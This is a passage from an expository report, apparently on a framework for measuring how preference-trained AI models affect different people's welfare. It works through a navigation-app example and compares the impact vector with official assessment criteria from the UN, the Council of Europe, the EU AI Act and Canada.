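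This lets the company calculate the effect on someone who took no part in training the model. If Dana moves to the quiet end of Ann's street and her preference vector is (−1, 0), her welfare is 0.19. The company can calculate this without retraining the model or going back through its past choices. It does need Dana's preference vector, or an estimate of it, which it can't get from the impact vector.

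Even without any estimate, the impact vector shows which kinds of people gain. With an impact of (−0.19, 0.23), a person does better than under a coin toss if 0.23 times their value for the east bridge exceeds 0.19 times their value for the shortcut. On a graph with one axis for each value, a straight line through the origin separates the people who gain from those who lose. The company could publish the line, and residents could find their own place on the graph.

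### The impact space

The designer also needs to know what other impacts are possible. If the model always takes the shortcut, shortcut queries add 1/4 to the first entry of the impact vector, because they are half of all queries and the probability is 1/2 above a coin toss. If the model never takes the shortcut, they add −1/4, and any value in between is also possible. On a graph with the shortcut on the horizontal axis and the east bridge on the vertical axis, these contributions form a horizontal line segment from −1/4 to 1/4. The contributions from bridge queries form a vertical segment of the same length.

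The impact space is the set of all sums of one point from each segment, which here is a square. The coin toss is at its centre. At both top corners, the app always uses the east bridge. It never takes the shortcut at the top left corner, (−1/4, 1/4), and always takes it at the top right corner, (1/4, 1/4).

Adding another kind of query changes the shape. Suppose that on some trips the shortcut leads to the east bridge and the main road leads to the west bridge, so the feature difference is (1, 1). If the three kinds of query are equally common, the impact space is a hexagon with corners at (1/3, 1/3), (1/3, 0), (0, −1/3) and their negatives. The hexagon is a square with the top left and bottom right corners cut off, because on the new trips the app cannot avoid Ann's street without also avoiding the east bridge.

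The first part of the framework's main result, Theorem 1, describes this shape in general. The impact space is a convex polytope, so it has flat sides and corners, and a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. It is built from line segments called generators, one for each query, which makes it a zonotope. It is also symmetric about the coin toss, because reversing the sign of every number in the model's setting reverses the impact. If one setting gives Ann a welfare of 1, the reversed setting gives her −1. With fifteen features, the space has fifteen dimensions and cannot be drawn, but the same description holds.

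The theorem also limits the length of the impact vector to half the average length of the feature differences. An algorithm that chooses only between nearly identical options therefore cannot have much impact, no matter how it is trained.

In the hexagon example, the model has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, and three kinds of query. It takes the shortcut with probability σ(*a*) on the first kind and the east bridge with probability σ(*b*) on the second, which fixes its probability on the third at σ(*a* + *b*). A designer therefore cannot choose the three probabilities separately. A less obvious part of the theorem is that the model can still produce every impact in the hexagon's interior, just as if the designer could choose the probabilities separately. The restriction rules out some patterns of behaviour, but for each of them the model can produce another with the same impact, which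 leaves everyone's welfare the same.

Each impact in the interior also comes from only one setting, ignoring differences between settings that don't affect any query. For example, if the app never had to choose a bridge, the second number in its setting would have no effect, and the square would shrink to a line segment.

The proof uses a function of the model's setting whose slopes are the entries of the impact vector. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this function curves upwards in every direction that some query tests. Its slope therefore keeps rising along a straight line between two settings that differ in such a direction, so the two settings cannot have the same impact. A standard theorem about convex functions then shows that the impacts leave no gaps in the interior.

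Similar results are well known in statistics. *Exponential Varieties* (2014) states that in exponential families, a broad class of probability models, each choice of parameters matches exactly one point inside a convex set of possible averages. *Gradient-free optimization via integration* (2024) quotes a textbook version by Wainwright and Jordan, in which the match is one-to-one only when the model has no redundant parameters. The unused bridge number would be a redundant parameter.

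Because of this match, a designer can choose an impact first and then work out the setting that produces it. For example, the impact (−0.1, 0.2) gives Ann 0.8 and leaves Ben and Cam at zero. To produce it, the app must take the shortcut in 30% of shortcut queries and the east bridge in 90% of bridge queries. Solving σ(*a*) = 0.3 and σ(*b*) = 0.9 gives the setting (−0.85, 2.20). This simple algebra doesn't work when queries mix several features, but a computer can still find the setting by minimising a convex function.

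### The utilitarian optimum

The utilitarian optimum is the impact with the highest weighted sum of welfare. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cam have equal weights. Averaging their preference vectors gives (−2/3, 1), and multiplying this average by the impact vector gives their average welfare. The designer looks for the point in the square where this product is greatest.

Impacts with the same average welfare lie on a straight line perpendicular to the average preference. Moving this line in the direction of the average preference, up and to the left, raises the average welfare. The line last touches the square at the top left corner, so that corner is the best impact. No interior point can be the best, because you can always move a little further from it in the same direction.

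| Impact | What the app does | Ann | Ben and Cam, each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1/4, 1/4) | no shortcut, east bridge | 1.75 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| (1/4, 1/4) | shortcut, east bridge | −1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (−1/4, −1/4) | no shortcut, west bridge | 1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| (1/4, −1/4) | shortcut, west bridge | −1.75 | 0.25 | −1.25 |

The optimum in this case is the corner that Ann would choose for herself, where Ben and Cam do worse than under a coin toss. They would prefer the top right corner, which would also win a majority vote on each issue. The optimum favors Ann because the shortcut would reduce her welfare by 6 and raise the other two's combined welfare by only 4. A designer who finds this unfair can change the weights or set a minimum for each person's welfare, then look for the best point in the same square.

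Taking each query separately and picking the option that the average preference favours also gives the optimum. The average preference is −2/3 for the shortcut, so the app should never take it, and 1 for the east bridge, so the app should always use it. The strength of the average preference doesn't affect the choice. If Ann's −6 were −4.1, the optimum would be the same corner, and her welfare there would be 1.28. At −4 the group is indifferent to the shortcut, and every point along the top edge of the square is equally good. At −3.9 the optimum jumps to the top right corner, and Ann's welfare falls to −0.73. Most errors in measuring preferences therefore do no harm, but a tiny error near a tie can reverse a decision that matters a great deal to somebody.

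The company can't avoid such errors when it can ask only some of the people affected. Suppose a large town has one resident like Ann for every two like Ben, and the company uses the average preference of a random sample. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much average welfare the company can expect to lose by not asking everyone. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. For this town, it is about 3.8 divided by that square root. With 100 people the limit is 0.38, nearly all of the 0.42 that the optimum provides, so it guarantees very little.

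The actual risk is much smaller, about 3% with a sample of 100 people, because the sample leads to the wrong corner only if fewer than a quarter of the people in it are like Ann. All of this depends on having a random sample of everyone affected, and a larger sample of only drivers would not meet that condition.

### Why the optimum needs ever larger parameters

No setting puts the model exactly on the corner. The logistic function approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them, so the app always has some chance of taking the shortcut. The designer can get closer to the corner by multiplying the average preference by larger and larger numbers and using the result as the setting.

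| Multiple of the average preference | Setting | Ann | Ben and Cam, each | Share of the optimal sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.67, 1) | 0.60 | −0.05 | 41% |
| 5 | (−3.33, 5) | 1.64 | −0.22 | 96% |
| 10 | (−6.67, 10) | 1.75 | −0.25 | 99.9% |

Using the average preference as the setting achieves less than half of what is possible, because the model still takes the shortcut in about a third of shortcut queries. Settings are also awkward for reasoning about welfare. In the table, doubling the setting from 5 to 10 times the average hardly changes anything, whereas doubling an impact vector always doubles everyone's welfare.

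Larger multiples do not help everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive a formula for the effect on each person, in which a query contributes a gain if the person and the model's setting favour the same option and a loss if they favour different ones. Ann agrees with the average preference on both issues, so her welfare keeps rising as the multiple increases. Ben and Cam agree with it about the bridge but not about the shortcut. Their loss on the shortcut is larger than their gain on the bridge, and it grows as the model becomes more decisive.

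The multiple the designer needs depends on *m*, the smallest gap between two options in any query, measured by the average preference and ignoring exact ties. At a multiple of ν, the model loses at most a fraction 2e^(−ν*m*) of the optimal welfare. In the example, *m* is 2/3, so at a multiple of 10 the loss is at most 0.25%, and the actual loss is about 0.11%. If the average preference barely favors one option over another on some query, *m* is close to zero, and guaranteeing a given accuracy requires a very large multiple.

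This matters less for total welfare, because a query on which the average is nearly indifferent adds little to the total, but it can still be serious for one person. Suppose Ann's value for the shortcut is −4.03, so that the average is −0.01. With a multiple of 10, the model still takes the shortcut in 47.5% of shortcut queries, and Ann gets only about 5% of the benefit that the optimum would give her on that issue. A company that looked only at the total would miss this, because the model reaches 99% of the optimal total.

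Developers usually limit the size of a model's parameters, and this can sometimes make the model favour the wrong option even when nobody disagrees and the data contains no mistakes. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with one person, three options, and a model whose parameter vector must have length 1. The first two options differ greatly. The third is very close to the second, but the person slightly prefers the third. Fitting the model to the person's choices in the usual way uses nearly all the available length to represent the large difference, and the fitted model then scores the second option above the third.

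Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget that goes mostly to comparisons that are common or involve large differences. Multiplying the average preference by a constant avoids this error because it never changes which option the model ranks higher. Under a tight limit, though, the margin may be small.

### How often each query comes up

Now suppose everyone's preferences stay the same, but the shortcut comes up in only a tenth of queries and the bridge in the other nine tenths. The impact space becomes a rectangle from −0.05 to 0.05 across and from −0.45 to 0.45 up. The optimum is still the top left corner, which is now (−0.05, 0.45). It gives Ann 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75, and Ben and Cam −0.1 + 0.45 = 0.35 each, so nobody loses.

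The app treats every query as it did before. Ben still loses each time it refuses him the shortcut, but this now happens rarely, and his gains on the bridge outweigh these losses. He benefits overall as long as fewer than a third of all queries are about the shortcut. No cars use Ann's street in either case, but her welfare has fallen from 1.75 to 0.75 because welfare measures the improvement over a coin toss, and a coin toss harms her less when the shortcut seldom comes up.

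Whether an algorithm harms Ben therefore depends on the deployment distribution as well as on how it answers each query. The framework assumes that the designer knows this distribution, but Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. If the company found in testing that 30% of queries were about the shortcut, it would calculate a small gain of 0.05 for Ben. If the share in real use turned out to be 40%, he would lose 0.1. The company can easily count queries after release and recalculate, but by then the algorithm will already have affected people. The calculation also applies one set of frequencies to all three people, though their actual exposure to each kind of query may differ greatly.

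### Utility as a sum of fixed features

The assumption that utility is a sum over fixed features is needed to factor Ann's preferences out of the average and to calculate everyone's welfare from a single impact vector.

The framework takes the assumption from *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), which calls its model linear social choice. That paper also gives each person a list of numbers, and it assumes the features are rich enough for some such list to reproduce each person's ranking of the options. It justifies this by how reward models work. A network turns a prompt and its response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and the last step multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If developers train only the last step, the reward is exactly a weighted sum of fixed features.

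How much the assumption rules out depends on the features. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) considers three options, each described by a single number, 0, 1 or 2. A sum over one feature can only rank them in increasing or decreasing order, so it cannot produce four of the six possible rankings. Suppose the numbers stand for no traffic, light traffic and heavy traffic past a café. The owner likes light traffic best, because it brings customers, and an empty street least, so a preference vector with one entry cannot represent the owner's ranking.

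Here too the designer can add a feature, the square of the traffic level, so that the three options become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The preference vector (5, −2) then gives them utilities of 0, 3 and 2, which matches the owner's ranking. The impact vector gains an entry, and all the results above still hold. However, the designer must also estimate one more number for every person, and Wojtowicz and colleagues found that squared terms clearly improved predictions of real choices in only one of four datasets.

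Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a small, separate adjustment to each option's sum. This can produce any ranking of options that people have already compared. But only the sum can score a new response, and a system in use constantly has to score new ones.

Hollender and Kraiczy also call linearity a simplifying assumption. They motivate it with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that some high-level concepts correspond approximately to straight-line directions in a network's embeddings. They think the assumption is more realistic when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, than when they are many human raters. The assumption therefore calls for caution here, because Ann, Ben and Cam are people, and their reasons for liking a route may not correspond to any direction in an embedding.

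Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only for an approximation of people's real preferences if training changes the network that produces the embedding, or if the features leave out something people care about. They leave measuring that error to future work.

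## What a measure of impact has to capture

Two navigation apps can have the same impact vector even if one answers ten queries a day and the other ten million. The vector is an average over queries, so it describes a typical decision, not the number of decisions, which Ann would also want to know. Governments and international bodies have listed what an assessor should find out about an algorithm, and the vector leaves out several of those items.

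### The criteria in official assessments

According to the commentary on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, the severity of a company's human rights impacts depends on their "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale means how grave the effect is. Scope means how many people it reaches, including those it reaches only later. An effect is irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the victims to a position at least as good as their earlier one. The commentary adds that a small company can have severe impacts and then needs measures to match.

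In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted HUDERIA, a method that applies similar criteria to assess the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors study the setting in which a system will operate, consult the people it may affect, and judge each possible harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. They then plan how to reduce the harms. HUDERIA is guidance that no government is required to use.

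The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, and Article 7(2) lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission must look at how widely people use the system, how intense the harm could be, whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group, and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. It must also consider the benefits, whether people can opt out, whether they are in a weak position relative to whoever runs the system, and whether the law already gives them redress. The attention to groups goes back to amendments proposed during drafting, which *Groups of Persons in the Proposed AI Act Amendments* calls a major novelty.

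Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe how long and how often they will use it, which categories of people it is likely to affect, what harm those people may suffer, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. The article exempts systems for critical infrastructure, which under the Act includes road traffic, so even a city would not have to do this assessment for its own traffic control system.

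The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. Article 27 concerns the listed uses, so the earlier date applies to it.

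Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Most of the criteria concern the model's size and abilities, but two concern its reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and it also considers the number of registered end users. For a similar reason, the Omnibus makes the Commission the supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, citing their "reach, impact and potential to cause complex and large societal harms".

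Canadian federal departments that automate decisions must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that scores a project's impact. Its 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and a project's percentage score places it in one of four levels, from little or no impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV). Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more human involvement in decisions. An earlier version described the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and the highest as "irreversible and perpetual". The current version treats reversibility and duration as two considerations among many.

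The twenty questions about effects on rights, health, income, the environment and so on are worth at most 52 points, slightly less than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on effects and no other points would score 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". No real project would look quite like that, but the example shows that the score measures a project's overall riskiness, not just its effects on people.

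The table compares these criteria with the impact vector.

| Criterion | Where it appears | Does the vector capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity of the effect on a person | UN, HUDERIA, AI Act, Canada | Yes, together with preference vectors on a common scale |
| Number of people affected | UN, HUDERIA, AI Act | With added features for exposure, and a list of the people |
| Reversibility | UN, HUDERIA, AI Act, Canada | Partly, with added features |
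| Duration | Canada | With added features |
| Probability of harm | HUDERIA, AI Act | With added features that contain the probabilities |
| Benefits | AI Act, Canada | Yes, together with preference vectors |
| Effect on a particular group | AI Act, Canada | Yes, if the analyst knows the group's preferences |
| Frequency and period of use | AI Act | Only how common each query is relative to others |
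| Dependence and imbalance of power | AI Act | No |
| Human oversight, complaints and redress | AI Act, Canada | No |
| Number of registered users | AI Act | No |

The vector leaves out volume, but the analyst can easily add it by multiplying the vector by the number of queries in a year. Counting registered users instead would work poorly, because it would miss Ann, who is not a user but whose street may be noisier than the homes of ten thousand users.

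Reversibility is harder to capture. The framework adds everything up, so enough two-minute savings will eventually outweigh a death, even if the designer includes a feature for the risk of a fatal accident and people give it a very large negative value. Under the UN commentary, by contrast, a company cannot offset a failure to respect human rights with good works elsewhere. Reversible decisions also leave room to correct a mistake, an advantage that does not show up in any single query. For example, a city can reopen a street next week if closing it proves to be a bad idea.

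The vector leaves out complaints and oversight because they are features of the institution that runs the algorithm. Suppose two companies send the same cars down the same streets, but only one answers letters from residents. Their impact vectors are identical until a letter changes a route. An assessor therefore has to record complaints and oversight separately.

The official methods sort systems into classes and attach duties to each class. This helps an official decide whether a project needs an outside review, but it doesn't help a designer decide whether to take the shortcut in 12% of cases or in 30%. The designer can use the impact vector for that decision, so it makes sense to use both.

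### Unequal exposure

The framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues averages over the same queries for everyone, but Ann hears every car that takes the shortcut, while Ben is in only one of them. The adjustment below is this report's extension and is not in their paper.

Let *e*_nz be person *n*'s exposure to queries of kind *z*, meaning the share of those decisions that touch this person. A decision touches Ann if the two options would leave her in different situations. Exposure is 1 if every such decision touches her and 0 if none does. Multiplying each person's utility on a query by that person's exposure gives

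U_n(θ) = E_z[ *e*_nz × (α_z·θ_n) × (σ(α_z·θ) − 1/2) ]

In the two-issue example, Ann rates the shortcut at −6, and Ben and Cam each rate it at 2. The app should take the shortcut if these ratings, each multiplied by exposure, add up to a positive number.

| Exposure to shortcut decisions | Ann | Ben | Cam | Sum | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets all of them | −6 | 2 | 2 | −2 | Ann |
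| Ben and Cam each meet one in ten | −6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −5.6 | Ann |
| Only Ann's exposure is one in ten | −0.6 | 2 | 2 | 3.4 | The drivers |
| Everyone meets one in ten | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | Ann |

When the drivers are fully exposed, Ann wins if more than two thirds of the decisions affect her. Reducing everyone's exposure by the same proportion doesn't change the choice.

Correcting for exposure matters most when an algorithm has many users. Suppose a hundred drivers use the app, each values the shortcut at 2 on their own trip, and each decision concerns one driver. Without the correction, the drivers' total is 200 and Ann's −6 hardly matters. But only one driver in a hundred gains from each decision, so each has an exposure of 0.01 and their total is 2. Ann hears every car, so her exposure is 1 and the overall sum is −4. Adding up everyone's exposure gives the average number of people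 each decision affects. Multiplying that by the number of decisions gives a better measure of reach than a count of accounts.

Because exposure differs between people, one impact vector with the original features can no longer describe the impact on everyone. The designer can still use a single vector by grouping people by exposure and giving each group its own copy of every feature. Take the third row of the table, and suppose that everyone meets all the bridge decisions. With residents and drivers as the two groups, the shortcut query changes from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0, 1, 0), where the first two numbers are for residents and the last two are for drivers. The bridge query becomes (0, 1, 0, 1). Ann's preference vector is now (−6, 1, 0, 0), and Ben and Cam each have (0, 0, 2, 1).

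If the app always takes the shortcut and the east bridge, the new impact vector is (0.025, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Multiplying it by the preference vectors gives a utility of 0.10 for Ann and 0.75 for each driver. The original calculation gave Ann −1.25 for the same behaviour. Utility is still a sum over a fixed list of features, so the results about the shape of the impact space also hold for the longer list.

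This requires a larger model. Fifteen features and ten exposure groups make 150 entries, but the designer still has to estimate only fifteen numbers per person because the rest are zero. The designer has to get the exposures from traffic counts and usage records because people's choices don't reveal them. Ben taps a route when he is about to drive it, so his tap shows what the trip is worth to him but not how often he makes it.

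### Large preferences and consistent choices

All these sums assume that Ann's −6 and Ben's 2 are in the same unit, which estimates from people's choices do not guarantee. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that someone picks an option depends on the difference in utility multiplied by how consistently that person chooses. An analyst who sees only the choices can estimate this product but cannot separate its two parts. A large preference vector may therefore belong to someone with a lot at stake or to someone who chooses consistently.

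Suppose Ann's true value for the shortcut is −6, but she answers the company's questions late at night and chooses with half the drivers' precision. Her fitted value is then −3. The sum changes from −2 to −3 + 2 + 2 = 1, and the app sends the cars down her street. A tiny change in her behaviour causes this. At −6 she would pick the shortcut by mistake about once in 400 questions, and at −3 about once in 21. If the company asked twenty questions, someone with a value of −3 would have a 38% chance of making no mistakes, and so of giving the same answers as most people with a value of −6.

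Someone who never makes a mistake causes a different problem. The model fits their answers better the larger the estimate is, so no finite value is best. Statisticians usually prevent this by adding a penalty for large estimates, but the estimate then depends on how many questions the person has answered. With a penalty of the strength that Wojtowicz and colleagues use in their data analysis, a person who always gives the same answer to one simple question gets a value of about 2.1 after 20 answers and 3.4 after 100, even though their stake in the matter has not changed.

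Repeating questions shows how consistent people are, but not why. In the kidney-allocation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse, 23% of the comparisons repeat a question the person has already answered, and people change their answer on 6.9% of these. Someone might waver because neither patient matters much to them, or because both have a strong claim and the choice is painful. The fitted preference is small in both cases. The framework includes a precision parameter, but it multiplies everyone's preferences by the same number, so the relative differences between people stay the same.

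### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Even perfect knowledge of how people choose would not let us compare how much an outcome matters to different people. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation could test the claim that one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. Ann's choices show that she prefers a quiet street to the east bridge, and by what ratio. But if we multiplied all her utilities by ten, she would make the same choices between outcomes, and even between lotteries over outcomes.

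Wojtowicz and colleagues justify adding up utilities with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. It shows that if a social preference satisfies the axioms of expected utility and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member of society is, it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the scale of each person's utilities, because multiplying Ann's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten gives the same sum. Someone therefore still has to decide how much of Ben's time equals a given amount of Ann's sleep.

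Harsanyi thought people could compare one person's welfare with another's by imagining themselves in each person's place, with that person's tastes. Robbins's objection to such comparisons seems too strong for everyday cases, since hardly anyone doubts that a broken leg is worse for one person than a stubbed toe is for another. But a route planner often has to compare effects that are closer in size, and it needs a numerical measure to do so.

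One remedy is to normalise the preference vectors, or rescale them to a common size. For example, the designer can divide each person's vector by the highest welfare the app could give that person. This removes the effect of consistency, because higher precision multiplies the vector and the best case by the same factor. In the two-issue example, the best case is 1.75 for Ann and 0.75 each for Ben and Cam. After division, the shortcut's values are about −3.4 for Ann and 2.7 for each driver. The sum is now 1.9, so the drivers prevail.

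Normalising has this effect because it gives everybody the same total stake in the app, however much they have to lose. Dana, who lives at the quiet end of the street, rates the shortcut at −1 and doesn't care about the bridges. Her best case is 0.25, so her normalised value is −4. The calculation gives her mild annoyance more weight than Ann's lost sleep because Dana's whole stake is in the shortcut, while Ann also has a small interest in the bridges. Dividing by the length of the vector instead would also be arbitrary, since the length depends on whether the designer records time in minutes or hours.

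*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scores how far the goals of a population conflict across several "problem areas". Each person or AI system gives every area an importance weight between 0 and 1. The researchers decided against making each agent's weights add up to 1, because the scores then depended more on the number of areas than on the agents' priorities. Suppose two equally large camps disagree about everything and find everything equally important. With one area, the score is 0.5. With five areas weighted one fifth each, it drops to 0.1, although the camps disagree just as much. Capping each weight at 1 instead avoids this problem, but it still treats two people who both answer "1" as caring equally.

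Another remedy is to tie the scale to something outside the choices. Suppose the company also asks everyone to weigh routes against lost sleep. Ann, with her lower precision, has fitted values of −3 for the shortcut and −1 for an hour of lost sleep, so the shortcut is as bad for her as losing three hours. Ben and Cam each have values of 2 for the shortcut and −2 for the hour, so the shortcut is worth one hour of sleep to each of them. In hours of sleep, the sum is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, and Ann prevails again. Her precision no longer matters because it scales both of her values by the same factor.

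Measuring impact in hours of sleep works only if an hour is worth about the same to everyone, and it might be worth more to a nurse who works night shifts. Money is a more convenient measure but a worse one here, because a rich driver may pay more to save two minutes than a poor resident can afford to pay for a quiet night. Physical measures such as decibels don't depend on wealth, but they don't show how much a noise bothers a particular person.

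Farzulla sets out conditions for comparing a measure across domains. The same thing must be present in each, a change in the measure must have a comparable meaning, and the levels must be comparable after calibration. These tests are also reasonable for comparing people. He also asks the analyst to defend the scale of stakes openly, so that who counts does not depend on which dataset was convenient.

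For a route planner, an external scale seems the better choice, because the main effects are physical and similar in kind for most people. For a chatbot that answers questions about politics or religion, a scale that everyone would accept is hard to find, and normalising may be the fairest option left. In either case, the designer should recalculate the decision on more than one scale. If the result changes, as it does here between hours of sleep and normalised vectors, it depends on the choice of scale, and that choice needs its own justification.

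### Choosing the baseline

Welfare in the framework is a gain or loss compared with a coin toss. When people say that an app has harmed them, they usually mean compared with how things were before. The designer can calculate this change by subtracting the impact vector of the earlier situation, ψ₀, from the new impact vector and multiplying the difference by each person's preference vector. In one of their extensions, Wojtowicz and colleagues allow for such a reference point and give the status quo and the random model as examples.

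Suppose that before the app, all cars stayed on the main road and half used each bridge, so ψ₀ is (−0.25, 0). The app then sends cars down the shortcut 12% of the time and over the east bridge 95% of the time.

| Baseline | Ann | Ben and Cam, each |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1.37 | −0.15 |
| Before the app | −0.13 | 0.35 |

Compared with a coin toss, the app helps Ann and harms the drivers, but compared with the past, it harms Ann and helps the drivers. The utilitarian optimum is the same under either baseline, because changing the baseline shifts each person's measured impact by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's setting. The baseline does matter for deciding who has been harmed, who deserves compensation, or whether anyone has fallen below a minimum.

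A coin toss treats the two options alike and needs no historical data, but no one has ever lived under it. Welfare measured against it also depends on which pairs of options the designer includes. If the designer adds queries in which one option is a closed bridge, any competent app will choose the other, and everyone's measured welfare can rise even if no one's journey improves.

Comparing with the status quo matches the complaints people make, and it fits the UN idea of remedy, which is based on the victim's position before the harm. Its weakness is that any earlier situation can serve as the baseline. If another app had already been sending every car past Ann's house, an app that sent half of them would count as a benefit to her. A company could even release a bad version first and measure later ones against it. It would therefore be sensible to publish both figures, with the date and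 source of the status quo figures.

### Indirect and delayed effects

The impact vector includes an effect only if a feature represents it. The designer can add some indirect effects fairly easily. If the café on the main road loses customers because traffic is diverted, passing trade can be a feature. So can exhaust fumes, using an estimate of the extra pollution from each car. A delayed effect, such as a child's asthma ten years later, requires a forecast, and the entry in the vector is only as accurate as that forecast.

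Effects that change the queries themselves are harder to capture, because the framework holds the deployment distribution fixed. Suppose the app always takes the shortcut and the east bridge, and half of all queries are about the shortcut. Ann's predicted welfare is −1.25. As drivers discover how quick the shortcut is, more of them plan trips that way. The share of shortcut queries rises to three quarters, and Ann's welfare falls to about −2.1.

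Noise that builds up over a night causes the same problem. A feature that counts the cars that have already passed Ann's house would depend on the app's earlier choices. The mix of queries would then depend on the model's setting, so the theorem about the impact space would not apply as it stands.

People change too. Ann may get used to the noise, or she may move out and a heavier sleeper may take her house. A new survey would then find less objection to the traffic, which would count in the calculation as a reason to send more. The company would need to record who has left and why, because otherwise its data would omit the harm to people who moved away.

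The Canadian tool deals with unforeseen effects by repeating the assessment. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before production, then review it on a schedule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews when a system handles many cases, affects many clients, works in a fast-changing environment, or is at Level III or IV. Repeating the assessment limits how long a wrong prediction can go uncorrected, though it doesn't make predictions of indirect effects more accurate.

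### Impacts as the work of assessors

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues made a more basic criticism in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021). They argue that an impact is a construct that assessors define so that they can measure it and hold someone accountable for it. It stands in for the harms that people actually suffer, but it can miss some of those harms. If the official impact of a navigation app is the number of cars per hour, a company can meet its target while a few lorries at four in the morning keep Ann awake, and no one has to answer for that harm.

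This criticism applies to almost every step in constructing the impact vector, because the designer picks the features, the queries, the baseline and the scale. The sums above show that changing the scale or the exposure can reverse the decision.

Official tools involve similar choices. Kaye (2024) reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the designers of the Canadian assessment have repeatedly re-evaluated it and updated its criteria since the requirement took effect in 2019. The same system's official impact could therefore differ from year to year. The instructions also tell departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer, so a department that investigates less may report a smaller impact.

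One reply is that all measurement involves choices of this kind, and leaving them unstated is worse. Wojtowicz and colleagues say their approach makes the consequences of such choices "explicit and contestable", and they leave open who should make them. This is a good answer to anyone who would prefer to measure nothing, but it is less persuasive for Ann if she cannot contest the list of features.

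Metcalf and colleagues would also keep assessments, but they want the people who suffer the harms to help define the impacts, so that the measure stays close to what happens to them. Some laws outside AI already require something like this. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2013 Indian law on the compulsory purchase of land. Officials must prepare a social impact study with all the affected families and discuss it publicly. If the land is for a private company, 80% of the affected families must consent.

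The Canadian tool gives consultation a smaller role. A department can deduct 15% from its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for reducing risks, which can move a project from Level III to Level II. Questions about consultation account for only 10 of those points. The other 67 are enough to pass the threshold, so a department can receive the full deduction without earning any points for consultation.

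Taking part in the assessment would help Ann only if she joined early enough to change the list of features. A resident who sees a finished impact vector can dispute the numbers, but she can't tell from the vector that the designer counted cars and left out lorries. Before the company collects any preferences, it could ask residents to keep a diary for a few weeks of how the traffic affects them. The company could then check each complaint against the list of features.

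## The weights that ordinary feedback training gives people

A company that trains an app on people's choices gives each person a weight, even if nobody there has thought about weights. RLHF fits a single model to the pooled choices of its labellers, the people who compare pairs of options. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the trained model has the same impact vector as a much simpler procedure that picks a labeller at random for each query and does what that person would choose.

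### Matching a randomly chosen labeller

In the two-issue example, half the queries are about the shortcut and half are about the bridge. Ann's preference vector is (−6, 1), and Ben and Cam both have (2, 1). If the company asks all three equally often, Ann picks the shortcut 0.2% of the time and Ben and Cam each pick it 88% of the time, so the shortcut wins 59% of the pooled shortcut comparisons. All three pick the east bridge 73% of the time.

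Training looks for the setting θ that makes the recorded choices most probable. At that setting, a tiny change to any parameter neither improves nor worsens the fit, which gives the equation

E_z[ α_z (μ_z − σ(α_z·θ)) ] = 0

Here μ_z is the share of labels that favour the first option on query *z*, α_z is the feature difference, and σ(α_z·θ) is the model's probability of choosing the first option. The equation means that the model's errors, multiplied by the features, cancel out over all the training queries. If each query is as common in use as it was in training, the same equation holds for the deployed model. Rearranging it and subtracting one half from each probability gives

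ψ(θ) = E_z[ α_z (σ(α_z·θ) − 1/2) ] = E_z[ α_z (μ_z − 1/2) ]

The middle expression is the model's impact vector. The right-hand expression is the impact vector of an app that picks a random labeller for each query, since that app chooses the first option with probability μ_z.

For the street, the shortcut entry of the impact is (0.588 − 0.5)/2, or 0.044, and the bridge entry is (0.731 − 0.5)/2, or 0.116. With this impact, Ann's welfare is −0.15 and Ben and Cam get 0.20 each, for a sum of 0.26. The utilitarian optimum, in which the app never takes the shortcut, has a sum of 1.25.

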